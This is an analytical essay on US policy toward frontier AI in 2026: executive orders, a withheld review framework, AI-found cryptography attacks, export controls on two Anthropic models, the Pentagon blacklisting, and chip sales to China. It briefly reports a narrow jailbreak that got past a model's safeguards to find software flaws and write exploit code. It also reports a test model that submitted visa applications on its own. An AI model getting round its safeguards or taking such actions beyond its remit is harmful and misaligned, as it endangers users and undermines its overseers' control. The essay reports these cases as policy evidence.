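If Congress passed a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for AI, it would be restricting an existing private industry, whereas in 1946 the government already owned nearly all the important nuclear plants. The government might have to compensate shareholders for hundreds of billions of dollars in lost business.

Classifying frontier AI research would also mean losing many of the researchers. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, and the think tank MacroPolo estimated in 2023 that slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some foreign researchers would become citizens or get special permission, but others would take what they know to a competitor abroad.

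Classification would also make it difficult to serve customers. Laboratories run their models in commercial data centres, some of them in other countries, for hundreds of millions of users. If the weights were classified, only cleared staff in approved buildings could handle them. American classification could not stop foreign companies such as DeepSeek from publishing what they discover.

These obstacles are stronger arguments against classifying everything than against Aschenbrenner's narrower idea of protecting the few breakthroughs whose details only a few dozen people need to know. Those people could get clearances while the company went on selling its older models. A government that expected a superweapon would probably start by protecting those breakthroughs.

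### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June, classifies the government's own assessments of AI rather than the research itself. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

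The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before general sale. The company can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that the section does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for developing or publishing AI models.

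The government had considered going further. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft asked for 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The signing was delayed after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called the president to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Officials who were sure that a superweapon was coming are unlikely to have bargained over how long the NSA could have access to it, but the security faction may have been sure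 and lost the argument.

Some of the secrecy has a mundane purpose. If developers could see the test, they could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But Iris Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes that government-funded research centres, which already hold clearances, check the tests.

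The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also compares covered models to technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors. Governments restrict the sale of some of these but do not treat the science behind them as a state secret.

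### A framework that nobody may read

The agencies finished the framework on time, but in early August the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was expected to exempt cheaper open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

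Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. The group complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has not disclosed the legal basis for the framework and is in effect choosing which companies may release their products. In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior officials took part in the discussions.

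On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its list of 30 withheld records, which fill 60 pages:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; cybersecurity law; confidential deliberations |
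| Draft of the executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Confidential deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to laboratories about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security; cybersecurity law; commercial confidentiality |

The office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the standards for Secret information (serious damage) and Top Secret information (exceptionally grave damage). By early November no court appeared to have ruled on the claim. The messages show that the government began clearing partners for early access to a covered model five weeks before it finished the framework.

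It is odd to classify a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure. The document may contain the threshold or describe the NSA's methods, which would justify secrecy even if AI were only a dangerous tool and not a superweapon. But secrecy also spares officials from defending their choices. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* quotes a White House spokesperson who saw no duty to broadcast even unclassified material. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, who mostly have not. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence of what officials expect from AI. It applies to how the government makes decisions, and the laboratories can still publish whatever they discover.

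### The lattice papers

That freedom soon mattered in cryptography, the NSA's field. Hendrycks and colleagues list code-breaking among the ways a leader in AI might dominate its rivals, and in 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in codes.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that in July Anthropic published two attacks developed by Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had examined for more than two years. Mythos improved on their best attack in 60 hours. The other was on a version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing to develop, and neither threatened a system in use.

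On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, this time on *lattice cryptography*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of stacked boxes. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds, so encryption can be designed so that breaking it requires solving such a problem. Quantum computers, which would break much of today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one, were not thought to help solve it. Governments and companies have therefore begun moving to lattice methods.

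Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of the problems behind two of the new standards. The algorithm is useless in practice because it needs a quantum computer that would take more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to researchers cited in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that Anthropic tried and failed to extend the attack to widely used systems, but that the result still lowered the company's long-term confidence in the two standards.

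Anthropic showed drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Leading cryptographers formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed the findings and issued a statement on the same day. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* names one researcher, Nadim Kobeissi, who had read the results in advance. The review was voluntary, as in 1981, but this time the company chose the reviewers and announced the result itself. Neither Anthropic nor the government mentioned any official request to cut or delay the papers. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, complained that a result with no immediate consequences had stayed secret for too long, feeding weeks of rumours.

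CNA (2026) reports that a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies on 2 December found that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, and that the White House repeated this on 3 December after meeting the companies. In a separate advisory, also on 2 December, the NSA called AI discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two assessments are consistent if the NSA was thinking of spies who store encrypted messages now and hope to read them in ten or twenty years.

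One detail in the NSA's advisory fits less well. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes the advisory as referring to companies, in the plural, that had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but Anthropic's published attacks have no practical effect on such systems. The NSA may have worded its advisory loosely, or laboratories may have told it about weaknesses that they have not made public. If they have, they are probably following the usual practice among security researchers of keeping a flaw quiet until the system's owners have repaired it.

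The NSA urged everyone to upgrade. An agency that saw AI code-breaking as a decisive weapon would want to be the only one to have it, and would regret Anthropic's decision to publish. But the NSA's conduct is only modest evidence that it doesn't see AI code-breaking this way, because American agencies and banks use the same standards as their adversaries and also need the repairs. An agency might also encourage upgrades in public while secretly using any flaws that only it knew about.

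### Disbelief or lack of legal means?

Under present law, even a president convinced that AI was a superweapon could not classify a method that OpenAI had developed with its own money. The lack of classification is therefore almost no evidence of what officials believe. The clause that rules out compulsory licences is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the president would probably have needed Congress to create such a system anyway.

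But a government can change the law or work around it. The United States had no secrecy law for fission in 1942 either. The Army imposed secrecy through its contracts with the universities and companies that did the work. An administration that expected a superweapon could likewise pay laboratories to do their most sensitive research under classified contracts, or ask Congress to make certain training methods secret. The bills that the Congressional Research Service describes are about testing and transparency. In June the administration used export controls to restrict particular models, so it does not always wait for Congress when something alarms it.

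The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a government that expected a superweapon would have been to ask for such a law by now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance was 0.3 for an administration that expected a superweapon and 0.02 for one that did not. The absence of a request then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.98, or about 0.71, and lowers the probability that the administration expects a superweapon from 20% to 15%. The 0.3 is low because the history of fission suggests that such an administration might wait. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act only after Hiroshima, and officials who expect a superweapon in 2030 may think they still have time.

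## What has Washington done when a model alarmed it?

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two AI models off the market, without asking Congress for a new law. It lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The administration had been in a legal fight with the models' maker, Anthropic, since March, so officials may have feared the models, wanted to discipline the company, or both.

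### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

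The next day Anthropic published proposals for AI regulation that would let governments block risky models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not immediately and reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

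Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a partner in Glasswing, had raised the alarm. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government believed the bypass gave Fable users Mythos-level abilities.

Anthropic disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. The company distinguishes a narrow *jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards for one kind of request, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the US government and others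 had tested its safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every frontier laboratory from releasing new models.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later gave a different account. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model after the government learned of the jailbreak, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to pull back the model. Both accounts could be true if officials called first, since Anthropic did say that the government had given it some evidence verbally.

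The administration seemed eager to end the ban. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, wrote that officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

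Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. In more than 99% of cases, it stops the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to:

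- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on misuse before publication;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was not new. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years.

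### Requests without an order

The administration also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit the upcoming release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 26 June that the company would comply and open the model more widely later. Gold quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

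Leicht reports that the government also stopped Anthropic from widening Project Glasswing, but gives neither a date nor a reason. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in early June, so any earlier objection did not last. Foreign partners may have had to wait longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its remaining partners at home and abroad.

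### Export controls on a chatbot

If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, American export law can treat this as an export to China, called a *deemed export*. The Commerce Department can also require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without first publishing a rule. It restricted some of Nvidia's chip sales to China this way in 2022 and 2025. Ghaffary and Eastland describe the June order as a private letter, which suggests that the department used the same method. Officials can act quickly this way because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on public consultation and court review.

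The method fits AI models less well. Someone who uses Claude over the internet receives its answers but not its weights, and the Commerce Department had generally not treated using software on someone else's computers as an export of that software. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended before the courts settled the matter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

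In January 2025, about a week before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued a rule that covered the weights themselves, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exemptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. The requirement did not apply to weights that anyone could download, or to closed models weaker than the best open one. The rule also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

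The Trump administration's withdrawal of the rule on weights is weak evidence that it expected no superweapon. Such a rule makes sense for a government that expects one, but American laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep their closed weights from rivals, and much of the opposition to the rule concerned chips.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

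On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| Law behind the label | Risk it covers | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
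|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | An adversary could compromise a national security system | Federal district court in California | August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | A permanent injunction blocks this label and related measures |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Any person could sabotage or manipulate a product | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

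The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim", but the appeals court in Washington accepted the government's case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on two incidents, one in which Claude declined to help researchers at one agency and another in which Anthropic objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found this fear reasonable whether or not Anthropic meant any harm, and that it attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term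 rather than to its speeches about safety.

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company has put the cost of the Pentagon's blacklisting at billions of dollars in lost business. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

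The label is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will decide the next war. It deprived the Pentagon of some of the best models available because of a dispute over two kinds of use. Officials could argue that a weapon is useless if its maker may object to a mission, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI also sell models, but neither argument explains the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which makes more sense as punishment. Amazon and Google are defence contractors and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so strict enforcement could have crippled one of the country's leading laboratories. Officials who expected a decisive race with China would have had good reason to avoid that.

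### Michael's threat

In October Michael presented the June controls as a precedent. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began by telling the laboratories to report incidents. In an interview published by the news site The Information on 19 October, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep uncooperative companies in line. He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department.

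SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, a Korean report on the interview, says Michael had pushed for the supply-chain label. He ruled out using Anthropic's models in the Pentagon as long as the company built its moral principles into them. He compared laboratories that ask for regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car.

The same interview contains evidence against the idea that Michael was guarding a superweapon. He worried about industrial espionage and said a Saudi employee of OpenAI had planted a listening device, but he wanted companies to be more vigilant rather than the government to take more control. Leslie Groves, by contrast, did not leave the Manhattan Project's security to its contractors. In November Michael also warned that, without a clear framework, Congress might write a law that could "kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief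 tech officer says government will detail laws*.

### A superweapon, a scare or a lever?

The June order most resembles an attempt to control a superweapon in whom it covered. It applied to British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones, and even to Anthropic's own staff. Congress similarly cut off atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. But much of the order's breadth is explained by its use of export law, which restricts foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5. Officials may have wanted the model recalled and, having no law for that, used the strongest tool they had.

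The end of the episode counts against the superweapon reading. The government let Fable 5 return to customers worldwide after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised to cooperate. None of the published conditions required Anthropic to protect the weights better against foreign spies or reserved the model's abilities for the United States. Lutnick wrote that approving the model would strengthen American leadership in AI, which could be said of any successful export.

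A narrow cyber scare explains more. It fits the trigger, the remedy and the decision to give Mythos 5 back to defenders of infrastructure first. It also explains why the White House made a similar request to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the danger was small, but officials may not have known that when they acted on a Friday afternoon. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the order's severity on a lack of intermediate options, so that severity does not show how serious officials thought the danger was.

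Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and Michael's story of a refusal followed by an order within two hours, suggest that officials were using leverage. Anthropic was also vulnerable because it had announced plans to sell shares on 1 June. But the alarm came from one of its own investors, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls even though Anthropic kept its two limits on military use. Much of what Anthropic promised extended what it already did. If officials wanted leverage, it was probably to get advance notice of new models rather than to take revenge.

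A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the quick reversal should change an observer's mind. It assumes that only one of the three explanations can be true, though different officials may have had different motives.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of lifting the controls within three weeks | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a superweapon | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% |
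| Narrow cyber scare | 50% | 0.7 | 0.350 | 70% |
| Leverage over Anthropic | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 25% |

The reversal does not change the probability of the leverage explanation, because successful pressure can end as quickly as a scare. It sharply lowers the probability of the superweapon explanation, but only if officials thought Fable 5 was itself the superweapon. If they instead expected a superweapon from a later model and used Fable 5 to establish their authority, the probability that they would lift the controls might be 0.5. The probability of the superweapon explanation would then fall only from 25% to about 21%.

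The laboratories have not forgotten the government's action in June. Leicht thinks that no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without asking the government first, and in August OpenAI voluntarily told the White House of its plans for Astra. If companies ask first, the government will seldom need to send another letter, so a lack of new export controls on models would not show that officials had stopped worrying.

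## Do Washington's AI programmes and chip sales match its rhetoric?

In June the administration was reacting to a single model. Its standing programmes and its trade with China are better evidence of what officials expect over several years, because officials had months to plan them and could have accepted large sacrifices if they thought the stakes justified doing so.

Senior US officials publicly describe losing the AI lead as a grave risk. In September 2026, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that no amount of money and no trade deal could make up for losing the lead. But he was arguing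 against a slowdown, and an administration that opposed one for purely commercial reasons would have had cause to say the same thing.

Announcing a new AI task force on 4 October, President Trump wrote that many consider AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This comparison makes AI sound less like a weapon, because both changed the world by spreading through the whole economy, as electricity did.

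On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that he first suggested the term to allay fears about AI's risks, and that in late November he expected the Securities and Exchange Commission to require it too. The term applies to all AI, so the Commerce Department now writes about "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". Officials have to use the term whatever they believe, so its appearance in a government document is no longer evidence of what they expect from AI.

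### Programmes that invoke the bomb

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation to Congress. It defined AGI as AI that at least matches people in every area of thought and surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. The commission also called for multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, which would oblige manufacturers to fill those orders first. Congress has not created the programme.

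Trump's order of 24 November 2025 launching the Genesis Mission also compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission aims to use AI for science, not to build the most capable AI before China does. The order told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI could speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. The order itself provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million for the mission, about what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest every four hours in 2026.

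Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 has more to do with war. He wants an "AI-first" force and has started seven projects, ranging from drone swarms to AI agents for planning campaigns. He accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, and he wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is an odd target for someone expecting a superweapon, because foreign customers could get a model up to a month before the American military. Executive Order 14409 has since offered the government earlier access, but only to models that companies choose to submit.

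Congress has taken one step that explicitly concerns AGI. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must study how AGI might develop, what rivals are doing and how the military should prepare, and report in January 2027. A committee costs very little, so this is weak evidence of alarm. But Roosevelt's first step on uranium was also a committee, and he waited two years before backing a large effort.

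### Federal money

For the 2026 financial year the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, of which about $9.4 billion was for flying drones and only $200 million was for AI technology by itself. Civilian agencies spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. Together, drones included, these sums are about 0.05% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year and a little over 2% for the 2026 plans of the four technology companies. For 2027 the Pentagon has reportedly asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, again largely for drones. Even if Congress granted all of it, federal spending as a share of GDP would be only about half the Manhattan Project's peak.

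A secret programme might not appear in these figures, but a very large one would be hard to hide. At 0.4% of GDP, it would cost about $130 billion a year, more than the roughly $115 billion the government requested for all its intelligence work in 2026. It would also need a large share of the world's most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

Low federal spending is only moderate evidence that Washington expects little from AI, because private companies are paying to develop it, whereas none paid to develop the atomic bomb. A government that expected companies to build a superweapon with their own money could spend little itself, but it would want control over the result.

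### The Accord and the Force

Washington has obtained very little control. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

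On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee. These milestones concern unexpected model behaviour, and none requires a company to protect its weights from Chinese spies or to offer the government a model first.

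The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority. Putting Clayton, an intelligence chief, in charge suggests concern about foreign threats. But Trump also told the Force to consult consumers and religious organisations, whereas the Army did not consult such groups about its atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

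The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use dangers, and on control of the models. Michael is building a system for laboratories to report breaches and jailbreaks. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

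On 4 November Michael promised that the Force would set out the laws and regulations that already apply to AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to Reuters. The Force does not seem to have done so by early December. A delay of a few weeks is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs, although it does not suggest great urgency.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the government to leave most of the work to the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will let them form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that polices American stockbrokers, which Clayton oversaw as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force would add voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needs further powers. Nguyen wants a national laboratory such as Sandia to take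 part so that the companies do not decide alone which dangers to measure.

The Justice Department has real powers, and it formed its own task force in October. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's aims include protecting American leadership from misuse of AI by foreign states. But the task force also absorbed a team that the department had created in January to challenge state AI laws, and its lawyers are to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The same officials are therefore supposed to guard against foreign misuse of AI while limiting regulation of the industry at home.

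| Programme | New money | Legal powers | Staff | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI programme proposed by the commission, November 2024 | Left to Congress | Priority for AI supplies | Not specified | None | Congress has not created it |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | None in the order; over $320 million from the Energy Department | None over AI companies | Existing national laboratories | First demonstration by August 2026 | Agreements with 24 organisations by December 2025 |
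| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | From defence budgets | Terms of military contracts | Leaders for seven projects | New models within 30 days of release | Military use of OpenAI, Google and xAI models; Anthropic excluded |
| AI Futures Steering Committee, December 2025 | None of its own | Advice only | Senior officials, part-time | Report in January 2027 | Report not yet due |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | None | Companies' own teams and auditors | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Six signatures and agreed dates |
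| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None announced | None of its own | Four leaders who have other government jobs | 12 February 2027 | Risk report commissioned; reporting system planned |

Most of these programmes would make sense if officials expected AI to be a valuable technology with some dangerous side effects. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Someone who expected a superweapon might share that preference, fearing that rules would slow the companies down, but would then have a strong reason to slow China down.

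### Permission to sell the H200

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, but it is better than anything Chinese companies make. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

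The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the other terms. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had normally refused such licences and now decides case by case. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each batch. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

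The bureau says these conditions should keep China's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. A government that thought nothing else mattered would aim for more than that. The cap compares only H200 sales, and American laboratories also buy newer chips, so they would stay well ahead. But the lead that Hendrycks and colleagues consider decisive could be as short as six months, and anyone who took that seriously would not want to sell China half as many of any useful chip as American customers buy.

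The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related older chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This was about 2% of its revenue. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. If the tariff applied to all these sales, Washington received around $600 million.

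About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large Chinese companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even 10,000 is five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped these H200 shipments, but gave no reason.

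Beijing therefore kept out more chips than Washington did, so the sales that American officials permitted are better evidence of their beliefs than the number of chips that arrived. Officials seem to have been eager to permit sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

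### Can a believer sell chips?

A government that expected a superweapon might still sell chips to China to keep it dependent. Chinese laboratories that train models on Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, and every order they place with Nvidia deprives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of revenue and experience. If a decisive contest approached, Washington could stop deliveries and leave China short of chips. Kessler gives a mild version of this argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

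Whether the argument works depends on when the contest comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the first year China makes 1 million chips as good as the H200. If it cannot buy American chips, its output grows by 50% a year. If it can, it buys 600,000 a year, but its own output grows by only 20% a year because its chip makers lose customers.

| End of year | Total chips in China without American sales | Total chips in China with American sales |
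|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 5.4 million |
| 4 | 8.1 million | 7.8 million |

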